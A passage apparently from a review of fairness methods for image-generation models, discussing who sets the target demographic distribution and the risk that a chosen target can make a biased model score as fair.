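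The third option is to let the user decide. Shen and colleagues favour this because views of fairness vary with the issue and the context, and absolute equality may not always be best. They set an age target of 25%, for example. Shukla and colleagues let the user set a different target for each axis, and Jung and colleagues allow either equal or real-world shares.

Letting users choose the target makes a method more flexible but doesn't settle which target is fair. A developer who set the model's existing skew as the target would get a perfect score without correcting anything. The person who types "a doctor" into a commercial service usually doesn't set the target, so the company often does. Publishing results for more than one target, as Jung and colleagues did for the ENIAC programmers, at least lets others see whether an improvement depends on which target is used.
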